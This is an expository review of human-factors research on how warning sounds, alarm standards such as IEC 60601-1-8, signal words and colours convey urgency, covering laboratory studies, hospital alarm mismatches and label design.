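An exponent describes how strong an effect is but doesn't explain it. Hellier examined whether part of the explanation was how long a sound seems to last. Faster sounds seemed longer as well as more urgent, which would fit the finding that length adds urgency. But making the sounds increasingly "unresolved" made them seem shorter. Hellier concluded that apparent length plays some part, but that its role may depend on which property the designer changes.

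Russo and Jones tested a simpler idea, that people respond directly to the rate at which a sound's pulses repeat. Speed and pitch are both rates. Pulses that repeat five times a second sound like a rhythm, and pulses that repeat 200 times a second merge into a note. If the idea were right, urgency should rise steadily from the slowest rhythm to the highest note.

Urgency rose until the noise repeated about 18 times a second, fell as the separate bursts began to merge, and then rose again up to 200 times a second, the highest rate tested. In the range where listeners heard a pitch, the exponent was 0.32, close to the Plymouth figure of 0.37. A third experiment confirmed that the sense of pitch became much stronger above about 35 bursts a second. People therefore seem to respond to the speed and pitch they hear, and a warning that pulses 25 or 30 times a second may gain little urgency from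 either.

### Pitch, loudness and spacing together

In *A Pilot Study on the Perceived Urgency*, Ellen Haas (1992) varied the type of pulse, its duration and the gap between pulses, all in one study. Type and gap affected perceived urgency, but duration did not. This need not contradict Hellier and Edworthy's 1989 result for length, because they lengthened the burst by adding pulses without changing the pulses themselves.

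The 1993 Virginia Tech study, *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals*, dropped duration and added sound level. It compared pulses made of tones played one after another, tones played together, and a tone that swept upwards in pitch, using gaps of 0, 150 or 300 ms and levels of 65 or 79 decibels. People found the tones played one after another less urgent than the other two types and took longer to notice them. Simultaneous and sweeping tones mostly gave similar results.

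In *Designing urgency into auditory warnings using pitch, speed and loudness*, Haas and Edworthy (1996) made 27 signals from every combination of three pitches (200, 500 and 800 Hz), three gaps (0, 300 and 500 ms) and three levels (5, 25 and 40 decibels above the background noise). This design can show whether a property still matters when others change too, which the 1989 experiments on single properties could not. Haas and Edworthy found that a higher pitch, a shorter gap or a higher level each made a signal more urgent. The signals rated most urgent were high, fast and loud.

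Designers cannot make much use of loudness to convey urgency, because Patterson's recommended range spans only 10 decibels, while the levels of the 27 signals spanned 35. Drake and colleagues left loudness out of their analysis for this reason, although they thought it was a dominant cause of urgency.

### Roughness and changing spectra

The Plymouth rules describe a sound in musical terms, such as pitch, rhythm and melody. Later researchers also studied qualities that are harder to write down as notes, such as roughness, the rasping quality of a sound whose loudness fluctuates too quickly for people to hear the separate changes.

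In *Urgency Analysis of Audible Alarms in the Operating Room*, Bennett, McNeer and Leider (2011) played two sets of alarms to 21 music technology students. One set was eight short melodies from an international standard for medical equipment, each in a cautionary and an emergency version. The other was seven new alarms, which the researchers distorted in various ways at nine strengths. They used software to measure hundreds of features of each sound and looked for those that correlated with the students' ratings of urgency.

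Only one feature of the standard melodies correlated strongly with urgency, compared with five features of the new alarms, including average roughness and how sharply each sound began. This suggests that designers who rely only on melody and tempo are ignoring several other ways to vary urgency.

When Bennett and colleagues combined the two sets, they found three different features, all related to how the sound's spectrum (its mix of frequencies) changed over time. They concluded that an irregularly changing spectrum contributes most to urgency, but their figures do not clearly support this. All three correlations were negative, between −0.36 and −0.56, and two of the features measured how much some aspect of the spectrum varied. At face value, then, more variation in those two went with less urgency. A search through hundreds of features will also turn up some correlations by chance, and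 the three features found in the combined set were not the strongest in either set alone.

The students also rated how much each alarm suggested anxiety, attention and severity, and these ratings were so similar to the urgency ratings that the researchers dropped them. The students had read separate definitions of all four words. Urgency ratings in other experiments may therefore partly measure how unpleasant or harsh a sound is.

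The evidence for inharmonicity is better, because the Plymouth group changed it deliberately and Drake and colleagues found that it helped explain their listeners' judgements. For roughness, the next step is a simple experiment that changes only roughness.

### Do people respond faster to urgent sounds?

Increasing loudness and pitch shortened response times in Haas and Edworthy's 1996 experiment, but increasing speed on its own did not. Haas and Casali (1995) likewise found no effect of the gap between pulses, but their pulses were too long for a fair test.

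Suied and colleagues used pulses of only 20 ms, and faster pulses still shortened response times by only about 10 ms. After the researchers removed unusually long response times, the gain was 15 ms when people were also following a target by hand (376 against 391 ms) and 6 ms when they were only watching it (292 against 298 ms). Suied and colleagues inferred that pulse speed would matter more in a real emergency, when people are busier. That is plausible, but a 9 ms difference between the two gains is weak evidence for it.

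Russo and Jones found differences about ten times as large as those of Suied and colleagues. Nine people kept a cursor inside a circle and pressed a button whenever they heard a sound. They took 524 ms on average when the noise repeated about three times a second, and 385 ms when it repeated about 18 times a second. Among the sounds with a clear pitch, the average fell from 483 ms at 50 Hz to 384 ms at 200 Hz. People tended to respond faster to the sounds rated more urgent, even though different people had supplied the ratings. The correlation between average urgency and average response time across all 13 sounds was −0.84. Nine people are too few to settle why the differences were so much larger than those of Suied and colleagues, whose slow and fast sounds were also closer together in speed.

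In Edworthy and colleagues' experiments of 2000, people responded faster to highly urgent warnings even when they had to do a sum, although Burt and colleagues had found no such advantage. Together, these experiments make it likely that very urgent sounds speed up responses somewhat. They give less reason to expect a benefit from each smaller step in urgency, since Edworthy and colleagues reported faster responses only for the top level.

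People may respond faster to a fast sound because it is easier to detect, rather than because it feels more urgent. Suied and colleagues suggest that the ear takes repeated samples of a sound until it has enough evidence to detect it. By 380 ms, their fast sound had produced four pulses and their slow one only two, so people had more chances to notice the fast one.

The effect of pitch has a similar alternative explanation. Suied and colleagues review earlier work in which people responded equally fast to equally loud sounds, whatever their frequency. People hear low frequencies less well, so a 200 Hz signal can seem quieter than an 800 Hz signal at the same physical level. People may therefore respond faster to high-pitched warnings partly because they sound louder. A designer who only wants a quick response can use either property without knowing the cause. The cause matters if the designer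 expects urgency to help people choose what to do first, because making a sound easier to detect would not help them choose.

### Learned urgency

The main objection to the Plymouth approach is that people partly learn how urgent a sound is. Burt and colleagues tested this with three warning sounds. People could rank the sounds by urgency from the acoustics alone, but the rankings changed after the researchers linked the sounds to situations of different urgency. Recordings of brain activity showed that attention still varied with both the urgency of the sound and the urgency of the situation.

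Later papers by Drake and colleagues and by Suied and colleagues disagree about what this experiment showed. The first says that a heavy workload greatly impairs people's perception of urgency, and the second says that the Plymouth rules still hold under such a workload. The change in the rankings is better supported than either of these conclusions.

The results of Drake and colleagues' second experiment are harder to explain by acoustics alone. They repeated their mapping procedure with 35 real alarms recorded on military aircraft. The main axes of the two groups' maps correlated at only 0.56, compared with 0.95 for the artificial alarms. Some alarms that sounded much alike differed greatly in judged urgency. The researchers suggested that a familiar alarm brings its cause to mind, and that people then judge the danger they associate with it.

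Anne Guillaume, a member of the same team, and her colleagues published a fuller account in 2003. According to Tran's summary, the listeners were pilots who judged some alarms that should have sounded very urgent as non-urgent, and vice versa. When a sound brought nothing to mind, they judged it by its acoustic properties alone.

Supporters of the acoustic account can reasonably reply that the first group in the mapping experiment judged only how different the alarms were. Two real alarms can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with urgency, so the two maps could disagree even if people judged urgency entirely by sound. The artificial alarms varied mainly from slow and low to fast and high, so their maps were much more likely to agree.

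Many of the real alarms also lacked some of the properties covered by the Plymouth rules, or barely differed in them, so even a correct rule could predict badly. Ten of the 35 were continuous sounds, which have no gaps between pulses and no rhythm. Of the 20 for which the researchers listed a rise time, 15 reached full volume in less than a millisecond, so the rule about quick and slow pulses could hardly distinguish them.

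The Griffon helicopter study supports the same conclusion. Ratings from pilots, who knew the alarms, did not differ significantly from those of non-pilots, who were unfamiliar with them. If learned meaning always outweighed sound, the pilots should have rated the low-altitude alarm much higher than the non-pilots did.

Tran showed that applying the acoustic rules can change how urgent an existing alarm seems. He played original and altered versions of missile warnings from military aircraft to seven former military pilots and 16 other people. Either raising the pitch or making it fluctuate rapidly alone changed how urgent a warning seemed. Tran also concluded that the existing warnings needed to convey urgency better, which is worrying because they require an immediate manoeuvre.

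None of this accounts for Burt and colleagues' result, in which the rankings changed even though the sounds stayed the same. The most reasonable reading is that acoustics determine how urgent an unfamiliar warning seems, and experience then adjusts that impression. Designers should therefore measure a warning's urgency again after people have learned what it means, because training might correct a mismatch between urgency and hazard but might also weaken an initially good match.

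Drake and colleagues also concluded that abstract alarms and auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they refer to, both require training, but for different reasons. An abstract alarm can convey urgency immediately, but people have to learn its cause. People grasp the cause of an auditory icon more easily, but the sound may not suggest danger in everyday life.

### Outside the soundproof room

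Most of these results come from small groups of listeners, many of them students, in quiet laboratories. The listeners usually only had to rate the sound, and rating it badly harmed nobody. A pilot who hears a warning also has to decide whether to believe it and what to leave undone while dealing with it.

Some later experiments came closer to working conditions. In *Empirical Studies Concerning Aural Alerts for Cockpit Use*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, 20 listeners heard low, moderate and high urgency in each of four families of sounds. After brief training, twelve people identified both the family and the level of urgency while doing a tracking task. This is encouraging for designers who want one sound to convey the kind of problem and its urgency, though the sounds had only three levels of urgency, and students in 1989 could put seven in order.

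The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports a test in which people heard signals while driving at 60 mph. Earlier laboratory and simulator work had produced five criteria for urgency. Drivers were more likely to perceive a sound as an urgent warning if it met at least four of these, and they categorised such sounds faster. The laboratory effects therefore seem to go in the same direction when people hear the sounds over road noise and during a real task.

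The exponents may be less stable. Gonzalez, Lewis and Baldwin (2012), in *Revisiting pulse rate, frequency and perceived urgency*, remeasured the effects of speed and pitch in a driving context, under four conditions. Speed was again the more reliable way to convey urgency, but its effect appeared weaker than in the Plymouth work of the early 1990s. A designer who wants evenly spaced levels of urgency would do better to measure the exponents with the intended users than to use the 1993 values.

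## Hospital alarms that did not match the patient's condition

During an operation, an anaesthetist may hear alarms from a patient monitor, an anaesthetic machine, an infusion pump and a patient-warming device, often made by different manufacturers. By the early 1990s, anaesthetists frequently switched these alarms off because they were loud, insistent or irritating. Researchers then began to check whether the alarms that sounded most urgent signalled the greatest danger to the patient.

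### Ratings by anaesthetists and students

In 1991, 64 anaesthetists at a national conference listened to ten common operating-room alarms and rated how urgent each one sounded. Twelve senior anaesthetists judged the urgency of the clinical situations behind the same alarms. The two sets of judgements did not correlate. Arrabito and colleagues later cited this result as consistent with their own findings from the Griffon helicopter.

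The 64 anaesthetists also tried to name the monitor or condition behind each sound. They were right only 33% of the time, and more than half of them recognised only two of the monitors. This makes the mismatch more serious, because someone who cannot identify an alarm must judge its urgency by sound alone until they find the right screen. Ten alarms are too few to reveal a weak correlation, but a weak one would not have helped the anaesthetists much.

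In an experiment published in 2003, eleven psychology students heard 13 alarms from two hospitals in Halifax, Canada, without knowing what any of them meant. The experimenters made all the alarms equally loud, and the students rated each one eight times on a scale from 1 to 10. The manufacturers of three patient monitors had designed a separate alarm for each level of priority, and the table shows the students' average ratings.

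| Monitor | Information or low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datex AS/3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Hewlett-Packard 66S | 4.9 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Dräger Vitalert 3200 | (no such alarm) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A difference between two averages had to be about two points to be statistically significant, so only the high-priority Hewlett-Packard alarm differed significantly from the rest of its set. With eleven listeners, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one point between the Datex alarms. Even so, the Datex alarm for a highly urgent problem scored only 3.6. The sound rated most urgent, at 8.8, meant that a Bair Hugger patient warmer was overheating, which is rare and has little immediate clinical importance. One anaesthetic machine warned of low oxygen with the same sound as the medium-priority Vitalert alarm, which the students rated 3.1.

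The Plymouth findings on pitch and speed explain much of this. The high-priority Hewlett-Packard alarm had a pitch of 2,900 Hz and gaps of 150 ms, while the other two alarms in the set had a pitch of 500 Hz and gaps of 1,500 ms. The Datex alarms stayed below 1,000 Hz and differed mainly in their number of pulses (two, three or ten), so a listener had to wait until the end to learn the priority. Datex had made its set compatible with the international standard of the time, but this did not guarantee that untrained listeners would hear the intended urgency.

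On average, the students found alarms about equipment more urgent than alarms about the patient's condition. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because an equipment fault can also endanger a patient and the experimenters did not collect ratings of clinical urgency.

Training may also change how staff hear the sounds. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, beeps at a lower pitch as the oxygen level falls. Anaesthetists therefore learn that a lower pitch means the patient is getting worse, although the Plymouth rules treat lower sounds as less urgent. But a busy person may notice an alarm's pitch and speed before working out what it means. Laboratory research on attention makes this plausible, but neither hospital study tested it.

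### Priorities in IEC 60601-1-8

A mismatch can arise because a manufacturer gives a problem the wrong priority, or because it gives the right priority but chooses a sound that does not convey it. The 1991 ratings could reflect either mistake, but the 2003 comparison of the three monitors concerned only the choice of sound.

The main international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, covers both choices. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard's second edition in 2006. Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but Edworthy (2023) explains in *Making It Easier to Listen to Clinical Alarms* that compliance is in their interest because they need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration to sell their devices.

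The standard has three alarm priorities, and an amendment, IEC (2020), explains them by how staff should respond. Staff should interrupt their work for a high-priority alarm and re-plan their current work for a medium-priority one. For a low-priority alarm, they only need to be aware of the problem and plan for it later.

A manufacturer chooses between these by considering how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would follow if nobody acted. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, a consultancy's copy of the guidance on priorities, gives examples for three speeds of onset.

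| Onset of harm | Time until injury if nobody acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seconds to several minutes | Stopped heart, extreme lack of oxygen |
| Prompt | Several to many minutes | High or low blood pressure, mild lack of oxygen |
| Delayed | Many minutes to hours | Failed feeding pump |

Manufacturers should set an alarm's priority mainly by how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could occur, giving less weight to how reliably the alarm detects the problem. They should choose the lowest priority that their risk analysis allows, and many types of equipment need no high-priority alarm at all. If a fault could injure a patient before anyone had time to respond, the guidance recommends an automatic safeguard rather than relying on an alarm.

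According to the summary in BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*, the standard does not assign a priority to each medical problem. Manufacturers or the committees that write standards for particular devices decide the priorities, and some systems let the hospital change them. Two devices in the same room can therefore give the same problem different priorities.

The 2020 amendment also defines a wrong priority. The manufacturer has assigned the priority improperly if a panel of experts would agree that a low-priority alarm needs action sooner than its priority implies, or that a high-priority alarm can wait. The 1991 study used much the same benchmark when it relied on 12 senior anaesthetists.

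The standard specifies features of the alarm sounds, such as the number of pulses and the spacing between them. The contents list of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006) also includes a table called "Attributes of perceived urgency". That table is in an annex of guidance, so manufacturers can comply with the standard without using it.

### The melodies of 2006

The 2006 edition reserved a short melody for each of eight categories, such as oxygenation, temperature and power failure. High-priority melodies had five notes, in groups of three and two, and medium-priority melodies had three. Bennett and colleagues' music technology students later rated these melodies.

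*Re-Sounding Alarms* (Foley, Anderson and Schutz, 2020) explains why the eight alarm melodies are so hard to tell apart. They all have the same rhythm, start on the same note and stay within one octave. Listeners frequently confuse the temperature melody, which begins C-D-E, with the cardiovascular one, which begins C-E-G. Patterson had warned in 1982 that people mix up sounds with similar rhythms, but according to Edworthy, the committee adopted the melodies without testing them on listeners.

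In later tests, people had trouble identifying the alarms. Foley and colleagues cite one test in which fewer than 30% of undergraduates could identify the alarms after training, and another in which only 2 of 14 nurses identified every alarm. The nurses did significantly worse when alarms overlapped. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (Ferreira, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes a third test, in which only one of 22 people completed two perfect trials in a row.

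There is less evidence on how urgent the melodies sound. Ferreira and colleagues state that the medium- and high-priority versions hardly differed in perceived urgency, but they cite the 2003 experiment, which used older alarms. They also report that people in the third test responded faster and more accurately to the medium-priority melodies than to the high-priority ones. The high-priority melodies should get the better response, but the medium-priority ones may be easier to identify because they have three notes instead of five.

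Many devices never used the full set of alarm melodies. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025) observe in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* that a device usually plays the general melody whatever the problem. When that melody sounds again, staff first have to work out whether the original problem is continuing or a new one has begun.

### Auditory icons and priority pointers

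The 2020 amendment uses two kinds of sound. An auditory icon conveys what is wrong by resembling it in some way, and a short pointer attracts attention and conveys the priority. Edworthy, who led the redesign, describes the icons as follows:

| Category | Auditory icon |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | Heartbeat |
| Ventilation | One breath in and out |
| Oxygenation | Irregular dripping |
| Artificial perfusion (blood flow driven by a machine) | Churning water and bubbles |
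| Temperature | Whistling kettle |
| Drug administration | Shaken pill bottle |
| Equipment or power failure | A motor that starts and suddenly stops |
| General | None, only the pointer |

The pointers follow the Plymouth rules. Ferreira and colleagues describe two of them. The high-priority pointer has ten pulses of 50 ms in two groups of five, and lasts 1.1 seconds. The medium-priority pointer has three pulses of about 155 ms, lasts 0.6 seconds and is an octave lower. The low-priority pointer has a single note.

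Designers can now change the urgency of an alarm without changing the sound that identifies the problem. Patterson had tried something similar with his undercarriage warning. Drake and colleagues had pointed out that everyday sounds may not suggest danger, so auditory icons probably need pointers.

People learn the icons quickly. *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* (2017) reported the first of the tests that persuaded the committee, comparing four new sets of sounds with the 2006 melodies. Participants heard eight alarms once each and then named them in ten rounds. Those who heard icons were right about 80% of the time or more from the first round, while those who heard the melodies were still struggling in the last. Adding a pointer made no significant difference to learning.

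Icons were also easier to locate, which helps staff find the right bed in a shared ward. In a later test, people doing arithmetic in background noise still picked out the right loudspeaker from eight 75% of the time when an icon played. People had been about as accurate with the old melodies in silence with no other task.

Anaesthetists and nurses then tried four of the alarms in a 20-minute patient simulation. They identified icons faster and more accurately than melodies, and reported less frustration.

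These results all show that staff would identify the problem sooner, but not that the pointer made them feel the right degree of urgency. Evidence from hospitals is also missing. Manufacturers may still use the old melodies, although a device that can store more than one set of sounds has to include the new set. Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (2025) wrote in *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* that auditory icons were not yet used for patient monitoring in clinical practice.

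### Laboratory tests of the new sounds

Edworthy, Talbot and Martin tested icons in an online simulation with 83 volunteers, whose average age was 20. Each volunteer learned three alarms, either icons or variants of the old general melody. They then went through three scenarios of about four minutes each, in which a patient's problems built up and the alarms repeated. The first scenario contained 12 alarms. Volunteers clicked a box to show which alarm they had heard. At the same time, they watched a stream of letters for any that matched the one shown two letters earlier.

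Some volunteers learned the alarms by the name of the problem and others by the order in which the problems appeared (first, second, third). This made no significant difference, but the type of sound did.

| Sounds and labels | Average number of alarms identified | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Icons, by problem | 10.5 | 2.97 s |
| Icons, by order | 10.9 | 2.87 s |
| Melodies, by problem | 9.5 | 3.37 s |
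| Melodies, by order | 9.7 | 3.82 s |

The volunteers' faster responses did not make them worse at the letter task. An improvement of 0.4 to 0.95 seconds is large compared with those in the Plymouth experiments, but these volunteers had to decide which alarm they had heard, and they probably saved most of the time on that decision. The three melodies were also variants of a single tune, so they were bound to be easy to confuse. The volunteers were not clinicians, and the alarms did not differ in priority. The experiment therefore supports using icons to identify a problem, but it did not test the pointers.

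Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, redesigned the pointer, the part of the alarm meant to convey whether a patient's blood pressure was rising or falling and whether the change was moderate or severe. A rising pitch meant rising pressure, and a wider musical interval meant a more severe change. A heartbeat icon played before and after each pointer. The new version added roughness and a rapid slide between notes, and gave the severe alarms a more syncopated rhythm.

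Twenty-six clinicians and 19 students identified the four alarms while putting pegs into a board. Accuracy rose from 80% with the earlier pointers to 90% with the new ones, but response times did not change significantly. Clinicians responded more slowly than students (5.4 seconds on average versus 4.7), perhaps because clinicians are used to weighing the consequences of a mistake.

The ten-point gain shows that a pointer can carry more information than it does now. The implication for urgency is less clear, because a correct answer required both the direction and the severity of the change. Accuracy was higher for rising alarms (89%) than for falling ones (81%), but the researchers found no overall difference between moderate and severe ones. They also changed several features together, so they did not run the test of roughness alone that was recommended in the earlier research. They compared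 their new pointers with their own previous design, not with the pointers in the standard.

Ferreira and colleagues did test the standard's own pointers. Twenty-nine young adults watched a silent travel film while a pulse oximeter's beep repeated over headphones. Occasionally, a single pulse from one of the pointers replaced the beep. Scalp electrodes recorded two responses: one that occurs when a sound breaks a pattern, even if the listener is ignoring it, and a slightly later one that reflects a shift of attention. Surprisingly, both were larger for the medium-priority pulse than for the high-priority one, averaging 2.5 against 1.8 microvolts for the first response and 2.0 against 1.1 for the second.

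Another 27 students then pressed one key for medium priority and a different key for high. Their median response times were 611 ms for the medium pulse and 674 ms for the high pulse. With the complete pointers, the difference was smaller, but the students still responded faster to the medium-priority pointer (664 ms) than to the high-priority one (700 ms), even though the high-priority pointer was estimated to be about twice as loud.

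The background sound is the most likely reason listeners were slower to notice the high-priority pulse than the medium one. The oximeter beeped at about 1,450 Hz, close to the 1,526 Hz on which the energy of the high-priority pulse was centred. The medium pulse was centred on 825 Hz and stood out more. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that their listeners were young students. Nobody rated urgency in either experiment, and a single pulse has none of the speed or rhythm that usually conveys it. The high-priority pointer may well sound more urgent than the medium one even if people take longer to notice it.

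The result is still relevant to hospitals, because an oximeter beeps through most operations. Designers may have to match a warning's pitch to the background noise, as Patterson did with loudness.

### The Philips redesign in Zurich

The best evidence from a working hospital concerns a more modest change. Philips, a large maker of patient monitors, worked with the company Sen Sound to make its alarms less harsh, keeping the familiar beeps and not using icons. The low- and medium-priority alarms changed most. The high-priority alarm became somewhat less sharp but was still meant to grab attention. The University Hospital Zurich introduced the new sounds in its operating rooms in April 2024.

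Hunn and colleagues tested 77 anaesthesia staff before the change and again at least four months after it. On a four-point scale, the alarms' average score for pleasantness rose from 2.27 to 2.78, but their score for how well they worked fell from 3.00 to 2.85. Staff also listened to nine alarms, three from each level, and assigned each one a priority.

| Actual priority | Correct with the old sounds | Correct with the new sounds |
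|---|---|---|
| Low | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| High | 81.4% | 89.0% |

Softening the lower-priority alarms made the high-priority alarm more distinctive, but staff then often mistook medium-priority alarms for low-priority ones. With 231 answers at each level, errors fell from 43 to 26 for high-priority alarms but doubled from 44 to 88 for medium-priority alarms.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. If staff miss the urgency of a high-priority alarm, the patient could die within minutes, so a hospital might accept more confusion between medium- and low-priority alarms. But a medium-priority alarm can also signal a problem that will injure the patient if staff leave it for later, as they might if they mistook the alarm for a low-priority one. Philips monitors also show the priority by colour and in words, which reduces the risk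 of either error when staff look at the screen.

In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, positive reactions made up 26.6% of staff comments about how the old alarms felt and 51.7% of those about the new ones. But the share of suggestions for changes that called for clearer differences between alarms rose from 9.8% to 32.1%. One person reported that the new alarms often went unnoticed in hectic situations. Even so, 71% of staff preferred the new sounds.

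The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the answers. Staff heard the test sounds from a laptop in a controlled setting, not from a monitor during surgery. They also had far more time to learn the old sounds, so some of the confusion may disappear with practice. The scale for pleasantness was new, and answers to its five items were not closely correlated.

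Designers may be able to make alarms more pleasant without making their priorities harder to tell apart. Foley and colleagues found that tones that fade like a piano note annoyed people less than the flat tones of most alarms, and that people learned what the fading tones meant just as easily. They do not report whether the fading tones sounded less urgent.

### Evidence of harm to patients

None of these studies measured harm to patients. Hunn and colleagues explain that this is difficult in anaesthesia because serious incidents are rare and their outcome depends on much more than the monitor's alarms. The argument that mismatched urgency harms patients therefore has several steps, some better supported than others.

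Staff are known to have disabled alarms. Anaesthetists and researchers said this was because the alarms were irritating and often false. A sound that is too urgent for its hazard may well be irritating too, but a harsh sound can be just as annoying when the problem is serious as when it is trivial. No study here shows that staff were more likely to silence the alarms with the worst mismatch.

There is also little doubt that staff miss alarms or respond late. The usual explanation is alarm fatigue, which the IEC defines as frequent alarms desensitising the people who should respond. Safety researchers have attributed patient deaths to it. However, Edworthy notes that its causes are still unclear and that researchers have paid little attention to the alarm sounds themselves.

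The number of alarms alone could explain much of the problem. One study that Edworthy cites counted 2.4 million alarms from 77 hospital beds in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day. Many were false, and people tend to respond to an alarm system about as often as they expect it to be right. No choice of sounds could make that many alarms manageable, so reducing their number may help more. Edworthy reports that hospital alarm committees have cut daily totals in some settings from hundreds to single figures.

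Edworthy also lists likely reasons why a clinician might miss an alarm:

- Another sound masks it.
- The clinician looks in the wrong place.
- The clinician does not know what it means.
- It blends with a similar alarm.
- The clinician is concentrating too hard on something else to hear it.
- The alarm is false.

The list does not include inappropriate urgency, although it could contribute to some of the items on it. For example, a loud, piercing alarm for a trivial problem can mask a serious one. Foley and colleagues mention research in which even a telephone masked urgent hospital alarms.

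The 2020 amendment goes further and counts a high-priority alarm that can wait among the alarms "considered detrimental to operator performance and patient safety". This is a reasonable judgement by an expert committee, but the amendment includes no data on how often such alarms interrupt staff or how much harm the interruptions cause.

Mismatch is therefore a plausible cause of delay and injury, but how much it contributes is unknown, because the same wards also had too many alarms, false alarms and harsh sounds. The Zurich hospital came closest to separating these causes because it changed the sounds without changing the rules for triggering them. A hospital that did the same and also recorded how quickly staff dealt with real alarms of each priority could show whether better urgency mapping changes how staff respond.

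## Signal words and colours, printed and spoken

The patient monitors in Zurich showed each alarm's priority on a screen as well as playing a sound. A drum of solvent or a power saw usually carries only a printed label. The label's designer has to convey urgency with colour, type size and a signal word (the word that heads a warning, such as Danger or Caution) rather than speed or pitch. A spoken warning combines a signal word with a tone of voice, and the two may suggest different degrees of urgency.

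### The ANSI Z535 scheme

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) covers safety signs and colours in its Z535 standards. The part on product labels, Z535.4, first appeared in 1992. Its 2023 edition defines the signal words by what happens if a person does not avoid the hazard.

| Signal word | Official meaning | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Death or serious injury will result | White letters on red |
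| Warning | Death or serious injury could result | Black letters on orange |
| Caution | Minor or moderate injury could result | Black letters on yellow |
| Notice | The message does not concern physical injury | White italic letters on blue |

Clarion Safety (2023), a company that makes safety labels, quotes the clauses that set these colours.

Danger and Warning refer to the same injuries and differ only in likelihood. Warning and Caution both use "could" and differ in severity. Likelihood here means the chance of injury once somebody has failed to avoid the hazard, not the chance that anybody will come near it. A live high-voltage terminal might therefore need the word Danger even inside a cabinet that people seldom open. The definitions give no probability at which "could" becomes "will", so Warning covers everything from a probable death to a very unlikely one.

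The scheme does not take time into account, because whoever prints a warning cannot know when a reader will meet the hazard. On a flight deck, where the categories depend on how soon the crew must act, a "warning" is red rather than orange.

### How people rate the words

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviewed about two decades of experiments. With few exceptions, people thought that Danger implied the greatest hazard and Notice the least. They distinguished less clearly between Warning and Caution. The review's evidence for this includes Chapanis (1994), who tested three signal words and four colours.

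Jensen and McCammack (2004), in *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, found the same pattern when 59 college students rated five words for severity. Deadly ranked highest, followed by Danger, then Warning and Caution in a tie, and then Notice. Deadly is not one of ANSI's words. Adding it would extend the top of the scale, where readers already tell the words apart, but would not help them distinguish Warning from Caution.

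People put Danger, Warning and Caution in roughly the right order, but they see almost no gap between Warning and Caution, where the official meanings differ most in severity. Someone who reads Warning as if it meant Caution may mistake a risk of death for a risk of a minor cut. Readers do distinguish Danger from Warning, although both words are used for hazards that can kill.

Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002), in *Safety Signs & Labels*, concluded from the research that people had not reliably interpreted the order of Danger, Warning and Caution as the standard intends. An annex to the standard acknowledged the problem and included a request for help in educating the public. NHTSA ran its own focus groups while developing air-bag labels for sun visors, and rejected the idea that consumers see any difference between Warning and Caution.

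Rating experiments may overstate the differences between signal words. People who rate several words in one session can compare them, but someone who buys a ladder sees one word on one label. The questions also vary between studies. Jensen and McCammack asked about severity, and other researchers have asked how careful people would be, so the answers measure perceived urgency only indirectly.

### What colour adds

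In a 1995 experiment, 30 undergraduates rated the hazard that signal words conveyed when printed in different colours. Red conveyed the most hazard, followed by orange, black, green and blue. Word and colour also affected each other's impact. The word "deadly", for example, suggested less hazard in green than in red, so a poorly chosen colour can weaken a strong signal word.

Colour in general also seems to help. In *The Influence Of Color On Warning Label Perceptions*, 33 people rated 24 product labels and found the coloured ones more hazardous and more readable than the black-and-white ones.

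Neither result shows that readers know the official sequence of red, orange and yellow. The 30 undergraduates' ranking did not include yellow, so it cannot show whether orange seems worse than yellow. In another set of experiments, 261 students' associations with colours and signal words gave little support to the pairings that standards organisations recommend. According to Young and colleagues, red may be the only one of the three colours that people interpret consistently.

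Readers also miss small differences between warnings. At one time, a yellow Caution panel with a triangle and exclamation mark warned of injury, and the same panel without the triangle warned only of damage to property. In a 2003 study, 59 students rated the hazard signalled by the panel without the triangle as significantly more severe than property damage. Few people are likely to notice that a symbol is missing unless they know it could have been there.

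### Trading size, border and colour

Adams and Edworthy (1995) extended the Plymouth approach from sounds to printed labels. They studied how font size, border weight and colour contribute to perceived urgency, and how a designer can trade one against another.

The calculation resembles the one for speed and pitch. Suppose that urgency grows with the size of the type according to Stevens's power law, with an exponent *m*, and that red type feels *r* times as urgent as black type of the same size. Black type then feels as urgent as red when

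black size ÷ red size = *r*^(1/*m*)

As a made-up example, suppose *r* is 1.3 and *m* is 0.5. The black letters would then have to be 1.3² ≈ 1.7 times as large, so 17 mm black letters would match 10 mm red ones. A designer who can print in only one ink could enlarge the letters to make up for the missing colour.

Borders work the same way if the effects multiply. If the exponent for border thickness were 0.25, halving the border would reduce urgency by about 16%. To restore it, the designer would have to make the type 1.4 times as large. That would double the area of the words, and a small bottle may not have room.

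A trade like this needs to be tested on the finished label, because the Plymouth group found that equal steps in different properties of a sound were not fully interchangeable. Size and border also affect whether people notice a label. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which passers-by looked more often at signs with thick, colourful borders than at signs with thin borders or none. As with loudness in alarms, a manufacturer that enlarges a Caution label so that customers notice it may also make the hazard seem as serious as one that calls for Warning.

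### Urgency in the voice

Unlike print, speech lets a designer vary properties such as speed and pitch. Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000), in *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, asked people to rate signal words that speakers had said urgently, non-urgently or in a monotone. The ratings differed significantly between styles. The researchers then measured the acoustic differences between the recordings and reproduced them in synthetic speech. Ratings of the synthetic speech followed the predicted order, so a few acoustic properties are enough to reproduce an urgent tone without a human actor.

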